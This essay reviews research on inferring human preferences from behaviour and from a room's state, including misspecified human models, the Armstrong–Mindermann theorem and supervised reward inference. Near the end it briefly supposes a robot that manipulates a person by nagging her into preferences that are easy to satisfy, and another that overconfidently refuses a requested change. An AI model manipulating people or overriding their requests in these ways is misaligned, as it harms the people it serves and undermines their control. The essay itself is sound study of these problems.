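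Suppose Alice had three chances to pack a box and took all of them. If each packed box gives her a one-time reward of θ, and θ has a standard normal prior, the robot's best estimate of θ is 0.88. The robot could also allow for a later purpose that makes packing worth an extra v. Her choices then depend only on the sum θ + v. With the same prior on v, the robot attributes her packing equally to θ and v, and its estimate of θ falls only to 0.65. To correct the mistake, the robot needs evidence of this particular plan, such as a booking with a removal company, and not just the knowledge that plans can continue.

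Letting Alice plan beyond the robot's arrival would be more realistic and would at least make such explanations possible. Chandra and colleagues' backward sampling method already handles unfinished journeys if someone supplies the possible destinations, which for the boxes would have to include a new home.

The boxes are there because of something Alice is doing, but Bob's room is messy because he hasn't had time to clean it. Cleaning competes with whatever else he could do with his evening, and the room doesn't show what that was.

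Suppose he has had five free evenings and cleaned on none of them. Cleaning is worth θ to him, his other work is worth w, and β is 1, so he leaves the room messy on any one evening with probability 1/(1 + exp(θ − w)). The robot compares a Bob who values a clean room (θ = 1) with one who is indifferent (θ = 0):

| Value of his other work | Chance of five messy evenings if he values a clean room | If he is indifferent | Evidence that he is indifferent |
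|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 22 to 1 |
| w = 4 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.16 to 1 |

A robot that assumes Bob had nothing better to do will be nearly certain that he doesn't care about the mess. If it knows he had an urgent deadline, it learns almost nothing from the mess about his preferences, and he might still be delighted to come home to a clean room.

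## How much does a wrong human model matter?

A robot with full information about Bob's deadline could still misread his messy room if he doesn't choose the way its model predicts. No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how much errors in the model distort the preferences inferred from it. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward function, researchers can manage the problem by improving their models. But if a slight error in the model can ruin the inference, their models may never be accurate enough.

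There is evidence both that a wrong human model can still be useful and that it can do harm. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) pointed out that noisy-rational models have worked well in many applications, and found that the inferred reward improves steadily as the human model does. Chan, Dragan and colleagues found that assuming Boltzmann-rational choice can leave a robot worse off than if it had learned nothing. These results are compatible.

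### Worse than learning nothing

Chan and colleagues used simulated people, because nobody can assign a bias to a real person or check a robot's guess against that person's true reward function. Their main test used 20 small random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Each action led to one of two states at random. The simulated person earned a reward for leaving any of three particular states. Each reward had four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The robot watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, so approximations in the inference could not explain its errors.

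The robot's score is its log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the true reward function. Lower is better. A robot that considers all 64 reward functions equally likely scores 4.16, and one that becomes confident in the wrong reward function can score far worse.

The robot's inferences were less accurate when it assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 and the person actually had some other bias. This loss of accuracy was much larger than any difference between correctly modelled biases. Chan and colleagues illustrate the cause with a small icy gridworld that has holes and two rewards. A person who plans at most four steps ahead can see only one of the rewards and heads for it, whatever the other is worth. The robot assumes that she compared the two, so it concludes that the one she passed up can't be worth much more.

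Such errors add up over time, as with the plant that a short-sighted Alice lets die whether or not she likes it. Suppose watering it loses her 1 point today, and a living plant will later give her 2 points if she likes it and 0 if she doesn't, with both equally likely. A robot that thinks she plans ahead takes each day without watering as evidence that she dislikes the plant. After five days at β = 1, it puts the probability that she likes it at only 0.7%. Its average log loss is 2.51, compared with 0.69 if it had kept its original beliefs. The average is 25 at β = 10 and 0.72 at β = 0.1.

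A low β therefore partly protects a robot from a wrong human model, because the robot never becomes very confident. Chan and colleagues' result shows the danger of a wrong model with β = 10. A Boltzmann-rational model with a lower β might have done less harm, but it would also have learned less from people who do fit the model.

In many cases, a better remedy was to get the type of bias right, even if its strength was wrong. A robot that knew the person was short-sighted, but not how short-sighted, did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. It did better even when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, planning only a fixed number of steps ahead and discounting the future too heavily. However, someone had to tell the robot which type of bias the person had, and each simulated person had only one, while real people have several at once.

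### What a bias can reveal

When the robot had the right model, a bias could make people's preferences easier to infer. Chan and colleagues' clearest example is a driver who wants to merge into the right lane, where there are two slower cars. The robot is trying to learn which of four possible weights she gives to keeping up her speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the two cars whatever the weight is, so the robot learns almost nothing. If she plans only three or five steps ahead, she tries to overtake by driving off the road when she cares a lot about speed and merges when she cares less, so the robot can learn about the weight from her behaviour.

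| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true weight | Similarity of fitted and true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.350 |

With four equally likely weights, a robot that learned nothing would score 1.386. The last column comes from a second method, which looks for a single best set of weights. In that column, 1 means the fitted weights are in exactly the right proportions.

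The random environments gave similar results. With 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the robot learned more than it could from a perfect planner. Strong optimism was the most informative. The next most informative was a reversed illusion of control, in which the person believes outcomes are almost random.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. That wouldn't help a robot that finds a room already arranged. The benefit also requires a precise model of the bias. In the driving test, the robot's model used the exact number of steps that the driver planned ahead.

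### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues asked whether a limit on the error in the human model also limits the error in the inferred weights. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, q(a) is the model's predicted probability of that action, and the sum runs over all actions. D is zero when p and q are equal for every action. If the model predicts that Alice will be careful 73% of the time and she is careful 80% of the time, D is 0.013.

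Hong and colleagues first prove that a very small error in the human model can lead the robot to infer badly wrong weights. The result holds for any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions. In each case, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as anyone likes in every state, and for whom each recorded action was the most likely one, but whose weights the robot infers with a squared error of more than half the largest possible squared distance between two candidate sets of weights. They call the error arbitrarily large, which is true only if the candidate weights have no limit.

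In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She gets more reward for high numbers if θ is near 1 and for low numbers if θ is near 0. She follows the Boltzmann-rational rule, except that when θ is below 0.001, she overvalues a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. If that interval is a trillionth wide, she picks from it fewer than one time in a thousand, so the model describes her almost perfectly. But if the robot happens to see her pick 1, it infers that θ is near 1 when it is actually near 0. They acknowledge that a real person is unlikely to have a quirk at exactly the actions a robot happened to record.

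Their second result rules out such quirks with an assumption called strong log-concavity. As the weights change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. An action that becomes less likely as a weight rises can't later become more likely again. With that assumption, they prove that

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is now averaged over the states the person visits.

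If the robot has unlimited data, the true weights fit her behaviour exactly D worse than a perfect model would. The robot's chosen weights fit at least as well as the true ones but no better than a perfect model, so the chosen and true weights differ in fit by at most D. If the fit gets worse quickly on either side of the best weights, two sets that fit almost equally well must be close together.

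The strength of the bound depends on c, and even the Boltzmann-rational rule has a c above zero only if the weights are limited. Suppose Alice makes a single choice, her true θ for breaking the vase is −1, and she is careful 80% of the time when the model predicts 73%. The robot infers a θ of −1.39, an error of 0.39. The bound allows an error of 0.50 if θ can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, but 1.97 if it can lie between −5 and 5, because people with extreme preferences behave nearly alike, which makes c small.

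Hong and colleagues also give a counterexample on a grid of nine cells. Going up is best when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between, so a person who acts sensibly violates the assumption.

They show that D itself grows at most in proportion to an error in the person's beliefs about the dynamics or in her discount factor, but the constants of proportionality can be huge. For example, with five actions and rewards of at most 1, if the person's discount factor is 0.97 and the robot assumes 0.98, the upper bound on D is 167, which is too large to be useful.

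The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. In three gridworlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future. In *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, they misjudged the engines or were still learning to play. Errors in the inferred weights grew less than proportionally with D.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version of the game with simpler controls. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the recordings and treated it as the true human. As they gradually changed the robot's model from a near-perfect player to this program, the robot's estimate of the pad's location improved throughout, with no sudden failures. This is good evidence that human mistakes don't have to be as harmful as the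 contrived ones. But the robot had only one number to infer, and the researchers improved its model by mixing in the correct one, which isn't available to researchers revising a theory of human choice.

These results are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues because a bound that grows with D allows large errors when D is large. Several of the people Chan and colleagues simulated always took the action that came out best in their biased calculation, and a Boltzmann-rational model with β = 10 may assign such actions a probability near zero. Chan and colleagues' finding about the right type of bias also agrees with Hong and colleagues' view that better human models lead to better inferred rewards. Researchers still disagree about how far real people are from the Boltzmann-rational model.

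### Which errors the model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) assumed that the robot has unlimited data and knows exactly how likely the person is to take each action in every state. They then asked which people the robot could misunderstand and still infer a good enough reward function.

How much error the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates depends on what the inferred reward has to get right. If it only has to lead to the same best behaviour as the true reward, the model works for anyone who might take any action but takes the best one most often, however biased their other choices are. The smoker who wishes to quit fails this test, because smoking is what the smoker does most. If the inferred reward also has to rank all worse policies correctly, the model tolerates only a wrong β. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no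 errors by either standard.

These results apply to Ramachandran and Amir's version of the model, in which people expect to behave perfectly later. RLSP uses the maximum causal entropy version, in which later choices are noisy too. Skalse and Abate found that this version is also robust to the wrong noise level, but its robustness to other errors is harder to describe, because the best action may not be the one people take most often. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single option worth 2, and another leads to a room with ten options worth 0 each. The second room has a soft value of 2.30, so the model predicts that people will choose the worse door 58% of the time.

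Nearly every model of choice fails if its discount factor is wrong. Suppose a reward function gives Alice 900 points for entering the kitchen, takes away 100 for every further step she stays and takes away 1,000 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, these points cancel out however long she stays, even if they are all multiplied by a thousand. They don't affect her behaviour, so a robot can't tell whether they are part of her reward function. With a factor of 0.91, she loses 10 points by going in and straight out again.

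The same problem arises with wrong dynamics. A bet that wins 9 points if a vase slips and loses 1 point if it doesn't has an expected value of zero when the chance of slipping is 10%, but is worth taking at 11%.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor may not give a nearly correct reward function, contrary to what they expected in 2022. They use a distance between reward functions that is 0 when both rank all policies the same way and is at most 1. Any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5, which they describe as very large.

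They also prove that no continuous model is robust to small changes in behaviour, and both versions of the Boltzmann-rational model are continuous. For example, suppose Alice barely cares whether the vase breaks. In a single choice, she is careful 50.25% of the time if her weight on breaking it is −0.01 and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.01, so a change of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. The distance counts this as the worst possible error because it doesn't measure how strong preferences are, although Alice would hardly mind the mistake.

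This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, whose bounds limit the error when the discount factor is slightly wrong. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one set of weights fits the data best, while Skalse and Abate let the robot settle on any reward function that fits, including one with the kitchen payments. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems don't have a unique best fit, and that Hong and colleagues never established when strong log-concavity should hold. They also reject Hong and colleagues' measure of error, because weights that are close together, such as 0.01 and −0.01, can lead to opposite behaviour, while weights that are far apart, such as 1 and 100, can lead to the same behaviour.

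Skalse and Abate recognise that their negative results may not hold if the robot considers only a limited set of reward functions. RLSP does this. A reward function with one weight for broken vases can't include rewards for entering and leaving the kitchen, so the short list of features that keeps RLSP from learning forgotten preferences also prevents many of these errors. This works only if Alice's true reward function is among those RLSP considers.

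### What Alice could have done

A robot can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never noticed the cheaper packet with more peanuts in it. A robot that thinks she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

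They tested such mistakes in four gridworlds with lava, where a simulated person showed the robot the best path available to her. The robot had a different list of the paths she could have taken. In every category of mistake, the median loss was zero, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change its plans. They also proved that mistakes cancel out on average if the person would have made the same choice from either list and each list is as likely to be the robot's as the person's.

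By far the worst results came when the person's list and the robot's list each contained paths the other lacked, and the best path was only on the robot's. The person's choice can then look like the worst one available, and the robot learns the opposite of what she wants. Suppose Alice can put the vase on the floor or on a low shelf, and picks the shelf because it is safer. The robot doesn't consider the floor, and wrongly thinks she could have reached a high shelf, which is safer still. If each step up adds 1 point of safety, β is 1, and she is equally likely to want the vase safe (θ = 1) or in danger (θ = −1), her choice should raise the probability that she wants it safe to 73%, but the robot lowers it to 27%.

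Freedman and colleagues also tested a more natural bias. People who have to show a path to a goal may consider only paths that reach it, but the robot's list also included a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person had to cross some lava to reach the goal, and the robot misjudged her preferences so badly that its plan scored 0.67 points less than it should have, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points.

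When a robot infers preferences from the state of a room, Alice's options are all the states she could have reached in T steps, so a robot that assumes the wrong T is wrong about her options. Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations and left other evidence, such as the state of a room, for later work.

### From actions to a single room

All these results are about robots that see what people do. Applying them to a robot that sees only the state of a single room requires further reasoning. The argument and figures below are that reasoning, not published findings about RLSP.

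A general theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, settles one part of it. Discarding some of the evidence can't increase the KL divergence between two distributions. Let P be the real distribution of Alice's behaviour and Q the one her robot assumes, both with the same θ. RLSP adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that lead to each room, so

D(P(s₀), Q(s₀)) ≤ D(P(τ), Q(τ))

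where the left side compares final rooms and the right side compares whole trajectories. A wrong human model is therefore at least as accurate about rooms as it is about recordings.

This doesn't mean that the inferred preferences are more accurate. Suppose Alice has a θ of −1 in the vase example with three choices, and the robot wrongly assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational and plans ahead. To separate errors in the model from bad luck, suppose too that it has seen a great many recordings or a great many rooms:

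| How Alice really chooses | D, recordings | D, rooms | θ inferred from recordings | θ inferred from rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs only the next state | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.59 | −0.67 |
| Always careful or always careless | 0.56 | 0.43 | −2.26 | −3.09 |

The divergence falls in both cases, but the inferred weight gets slightly better for a short-sighted Alice and worse for an Alice who acts out of habit. Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't rule out the second result because it requires log-concavity, which can fail when we sum over possible pasts. In this example, the log-probability of a broken vase is convex in θ when θ is below about −1.7, even if Alice is perfectly Boltzmann-rational.

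The discarded evidence could also have shown that the model was wrong. A short-sighted Alice is careful 73% of the time at every choice, whereas the Boltzmann-rational model predicts that she becomes less careful towards the end. A robot that used recordings to compare the best-fitting version of that model with the correct model would need, on average, about 250 recordings of a short-sighted Alice, or 12 of a creature of habit, before the evidence favoured the correct model by 20 to 1. A robot that saw only the final rooms could never tell the two models apart, however many rooms it saw, because some value of θ reproduces any share of intact vases exactly.

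Freedman and colleagues point out that when a person does something a robot's model rules out, the robot should treat this as a warning and switch to some safe behaviour. Shah and colleagues report that when RLSP knew where Alice had started but had the wrong T, it often detected that she couldn't have got from there to the observed state. But a systematic bias in a person's choices can't trigger this kind of warning, because the Boltzmann-rational model gives every available action some probability.

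How badly a single room can mislead a robot depends on how long Alice has been acting. The next table gives the robot's average log loss after it sees one room, when the three usual values of θ are equally likely and β is 1. A robot that infers nothing scores 1.10.

| How Alice really chooses | Number of choices | Log loss with the correct model | Log loss if the robot assumes Boltzmann-rational choice |
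|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs only the next state | 3 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Weighs only the next state | 10 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Always careful or always careless | 3 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Always careful or always careless | 10 | 0.64 | 1.49 |

After three choices, the wrong model does little harm and the robot still gains from looking at the room, but after ten it would do better not to look. Most of the harm comes from the case where Alice doesn't care about the vase but happens to have careful habits. She leaves it intact half the time, and when she does, the robot is 99.8% sure that she wants it whole. This mistake would only make the robot too careful with a vase, but the same overconfidence would matter more if it led the robot to refuse a change Alice had asked for.

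Skalse and Abate's result about β is also less reassuring for RLSP. With unlimited data, a wrong β changes the size of the weights but not which policies are better. The size matters when the robot balances the inferred preferences against Alice's instructions. If it assumes too high a β, it may penalise a broken vase so little that it breaks the vase to save time.

The tests of RLSP in these papers don't show how much a wrong human model matters in practice. Shah and colleagues tried wrong values of T and unknown starting states, but not a systematically biased Alice. Lindner and colleagues took their observed states from trained programs, not from biased people. An arXiv search for a test of RLSP with such an Alice found none, although one may exist elsewhere. Such a test wouldn't be hard to run, since Shah and colleagues have published their code and Chan and colleagues have defined suitable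 planners.

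## Can preferences be separated from biases?

In a simulation, researchers know which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes because they programmed the mistakes in. With a real person, someone has to decide which actions show what she wants and which show a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete knowledge of her behaviour isn't enough to tell them apart.

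### One behaviour, many explanations

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function, which fits a policy π if p(R) = π. It proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This holds because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π.

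In an invented example, Alice always drinks tea in the morning and coffee in the evening. Each row of the table is a pair that predicts this perfectly:

| How Alice chooses | Reward for morning tea | Morning coffee | Evening tea | Evening coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the drink with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always takes the drink with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
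| Takes tea, then coffee, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the better drink in the morning, copies her friends in the evening | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row Alice is perfectly rational, in the second she is perfectly anti-rational, and in the third she wants nothing. The last row describes an ordinary human situation, in which coffee keeps her awake but she drinks it to be sociable. A helpful robot would serve coffee in the evening if it believed the first row and tea if it believed the last.

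If Alice always chose perfectly, watching her in many different environments could remove much of the usual ambiguity about her rewards. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot can already predict everything she will do, so it has nothing left to learn by watching her.

The robot can't guarantee a small loss by choosing cautiously either. Suppose it must choose one of two drinks for Alice, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. If it picks tea, she may lose 2 points compared with the better choice. If it tosses a coin, she may still lose 1 point on average. The paper borrows a general theorem that whatever a robot does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. Without assumptions about the planner, the robot can't rule out that reward function.

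### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. This measure depends on the programming language, so they consider only languages that can express basic operations briefly.

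Any planner and reward that fit Alice's behaviour must together produce her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the first three rows of the table are hardly more complex than it. A program that contains the policy needs only a few more lines to define a planner that ignores the reward, or a reward that gives 1 point for whatever the policy does. Such a reward gives the robot no goal beyond copying Alice, so it is as uninformative as the degenerate reward that favours only s₀.

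A pair that people would call reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The policy specifies what each person would pay, but a reasonable pair must also specify how much of that price is a mistake.

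People don't agree on what counts as a mistake. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair therefore contains information about the person judging Alice as well as about Alice.

This step is the weakest part of Armstrong and Mindermann's case. They argue for it informally and label it a conjecture. If Alice's brain stores what she wants separately from how she plans, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain both, and the reasonable pair could be about as simple as the empty ones.

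Their argument about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a planner and a reward together fit Alice's behavior, reversing both gives another pair that fits. A program that looks for the lowest number is as short as one that looks for the highest, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether Alice pursues what she likes or what she dislikes. Measures that also count computing time have the same problem.

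### What a normative assumption adds

To choose among the pairs, the robot needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that observation alone can't supply. The paper connects this to David Hume's argument that facts alone never imply what ought to be. In terms of probability, the robot needs

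P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. Watching Alice reveals π, but P(p), the probability of each planner before the robot sees any behaviour, has to come from somewhere else.

The theorem applies to people too, yet they infer one another's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. For example, almost everyone would assume that a woman who runs for a train and misses it wanted to catch it.

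Examining a person's brain might provide some of the missing evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand and Bob behaves as if his is stronger. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. These opposite goals lead to the same call. An observer could tell them apart if her decision procedure were written as a program with variables named "cards" and "Bob's behaviour". But a brain has no such labels, so the observer would have to work out what each part of it represents.

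### An Alice who acts against her wishes

The vase example is ambiguous in the same way. The vase could be intact because Alice guards it, because she wants it broken but always acts against her wishes, or because she keeps close to the wall for no reason.

In the Boltzmann model, behaviour depends only on the product of β and θ. The anti-rational Alice, who wants the vase broken (θ = 1) but has β = −1, therefore behaves exactly like an Alice who wants it intact (θ = −1) and has β = 1. RLSP excludes the anti-rational Alice by fixing β at 1.

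Suppose the robot allows for both values of β in the example with three choices, and starts with the usual three values of θ equally likely. The last column assumes that it goes on to see a great many such rooms, with 54% of the vases intact:

| Initial probability that Alice acts for her wishes (β = 1) | Belief that she wants the vase whole, after one intact vase | Belief that she wants it broken | Belief that she wants it whole, after many rooms |
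|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Seeing more rooms eventually lets the robot rule out indifference, but it never changes the probability the robot assigns to Alice acting to fulfil her wishes. Asking her wouldn't help, because answering is also behaviour. If she disliked the vase but always acted against her wishes, she would say she likes it.

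Nobody would seriously assign a probability of one half to Alice being anti-rational. It is reasonable to be confident that she isn't, but that confidence comes from what people already believe about one another, not from the state of the vase.

### Learning the planner from examples

A robot might learn the planner from data if it started with some further information. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested two ways of supplying that information. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A robot that knew people underestimate how long tasks take wouldn't conclude that the student enjoys losing sleep.

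Both methods assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They represent the person's planner as a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated steps of Bellman's method. The first method is given the person's reward function in some environments. It trains the planner on those, freezes it, and then searches for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour elsewhere. The second method has no known rewards but assumes that people are nearly rational. It first trains the planner to imitate simulated perfect choosers, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

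The researchers simulated 12 kinds of people in random 14-by-14 gridworlds with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Six made no random errors: a perfect chooser, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and people who were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each method received 8,000 policies, and the method with known rewards had the reward functions for 7,000 of them. The score is the share of the available true reward that a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward:

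| Method, always with the same kind of network | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect choice | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann-rational choice | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting near rationality | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The last row is the theorem in practice. Without help, the program found pairs that reproduced the behaviour but whose rewards were almost useless.

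Learning the planner scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher than assuming Boltzmann rationality, but using a network lowered the score. When the person chose perfectly, an exact planning calculation scored 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning, but their full results are more favourable to learning. The exact calculation did better than the planner learned from known rewards for all six people who made no random errors, including those with biases. However, it scored only 8.7% for the ordinary Boltzmann-rational person and averaged 71.9% over all 12 people, well below both learned planners.

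The test was also forgiving. Shah later told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that success mostly depended on identifying the square with the highest reward. He had expected known rewards to help much more than the assumption of near-rationality, and was surprised by how small the difference was.

By then he considered known rewards "unrealistic in practice" and doubted that the paper would matter for aligning very capable AI. He had also come to see the Boltzmann model as reasonable, although it leads to wrong inferences about preferences when people make systematic mistakes.

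### Learning the reward directly

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) also relies on known rewards but doesn't model the planner. It trains a network on many tasks. For each task, the network receives recordings of someone's behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. The network learns to predict the reward of any state from the recordings by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the labels.

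Under squared error, the best prediction of a state's reward is its average reward among all the people who might have behaved this way. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough training tasks, the predictions approach this average. A robot that maximises the predicted reward then does as well, on average, as the recordings allow. The proof requires that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds the best fit, and that the labelled states cover everywhere the robot might go. The people the robot meets in use must also behave like those in the training data.

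This guarantee is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the labels contain the missing information about planners. If the method were trained on homes like the ones in the vase example, it would give a broken vase a weight of about −0.79 after observing an intact one. If a tenth of the people in those homes acted against their own wishes, it would learn a weight of −0.63, without any explicit assumption that such people exist.

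The main tests used a simulated robot arm and 1,280 training tasks, each with 10,000 labelled states. A score of 0 means the arm or object stayed as far from its goal as it began, and 1 means it was at the goal throughout. In one test, the recordings showed an arm that reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82 at moving the object there, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the recorded behaviour scored zero or less.

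In another test, the recorded arm circled the mirror image of the goal, much as an anti-rational Alice would head away from what she wants. The method still scored 0.93 at reaching the goal, compared with 0.96 with the true reward. A program can infer a goal from completely wrong behaviour if it has seen enough examples of how the behaviour goes wrong.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tried a version of the method on the 2019 gridworlds. It matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards for all 12 kinds of people, with scores close to the maximum. But scripts generated the behaviour in both sets of tests, and no human took part. The robot arm also sometimes earned high predicted rewards without doing the task, because the inferred reward was flawed where the labelled states had left gaps. Keeping the arm close to the recorded behaviour doesn't fix this when that behaviour is wrong.

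### Where known rewards could come from

The simulator supplied the true rewards in all these tests. Schwarzer and colleagues describe doing without it as an important open problem. Their main tests with the arm used 12.8 million labelled states. A resident who had to label 10,000 possible states of their own home, at ten seconds each, would need about 28 hours.

A reward with a short description needs far fewer labels. When the researchers trained a network to predict only the position of the goal and used a scripted controller to move the arm, it scored 0.93 at reaching with 80 tasks and one label for each. The original method scored 0.50 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states for each. RLSP's reward is also short, so a label for a home could be a few weights for things like broken vases and dusty shelves. Someone would still have to know which features to include and what weights each resident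 gives them.

Residents could fill in a questionnaire, as people did in the study of why objects go where they go. But an answer is also a choice, and it may reflect politeness, the wording of the question or a poor memory. To treat the answer as the true reward, the robot has to assume that what people say reflects their preferences more accurately than what they do. This is often plausible, as with a smoker who says he wants to quit, but it is also a normative assumption.

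Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets, a neater source of known rewards that economists use in experiments. If people want tickets at all, and value a gamble by its average worth, then two tickets are exactly twice as good as one, so the experimenter knows the reward. This could help to measure how people plan in a laboratory game, but it assumes that they treat probabilities correctly, which researchers studying bias might want to test. Applying the results outside the laboratory also assumes that people plan there as they do in the game, and Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

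A program can't train on a thousand cities with known rewards, because nobody has scored the possible states of even one city, and residents would disagree about the scores. A new city might also differ from all earlier ones, and then the guarantee for supervised learning wouldn't apply.

### When shared assumptions are enough

A robot doesn't need a complete theory of human bias for most household tasks. It can assume that people usually act in line with their wishes and do familiar things fairly well, and few people would object. In the 2019 experiment, assuming near-rationality worked almost as well as having 7,000 known reward functions. Skalse and Abate's robustness results also hold under many biases, as long as people take the best action more often than any other. In his interview with Filan, Shah compared such assumptions with the belief that the future will resemble the past, which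 observation can't prove either. Even Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions and enough data will suffice.

This reply is convincing for the vase, because it is uncontroversial that Alice wants it whole. It fails when people disagree about what counts as a bias. Shah gave Filan the example of someone who would rather be healthy but eats cake because of a short-term bias. Filan objected that a person can care about living long and still enjoy some cake, and that the same person also puts on a seat belt. Shah answered that a program could explain both behaviors by inferring that people want to avoid violent accidents but don't mind dying of whatever cake causes. Adding distinctions like this can reinterpret any bias as a preference.

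The same question can arise in a home. If Alice's hallway is full of old newspapers, she may treasure them, or she may be unable to throw things away and wish she could. Her sister and her neighbour might disagree about which it is, and Alice might give different answers on different days. A robot doesn't need to know which is true if it only has to avoid damaging the newspapers, but it does if it has been asked to make the house nicer.

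Shared assumptions are also less reliable when the robot can change how people behave. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a program that concludes people like a product because they buy it after a manipulative advertisement. Suppose a robot nags Alice until she locks the vase in a cupboard. She may now want it there, or she may have given in without changing her mind. If the robot assigns even a small probability to her wishes having changed, it may gain by pushing her towards wishes that are easy to satisfy.

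A city planner can rely even less on ordinary assumptions, because few people have ever designed a city and nobody is close to perfect at it. Shah imagines an assistant that reads about urban design, studies what earlier planners did, surveys future residents and checks its plans with whoever asked for them, rather than a robot that learns what a good city is by watching one person. Those sources contain much more information than a single room, but they are human behaviour too. If residents oppose a new tram line, the assistant has to judge whether they have foreseen a real nuisance or are overestimating a small one, and the residents may disagree about that themselves.
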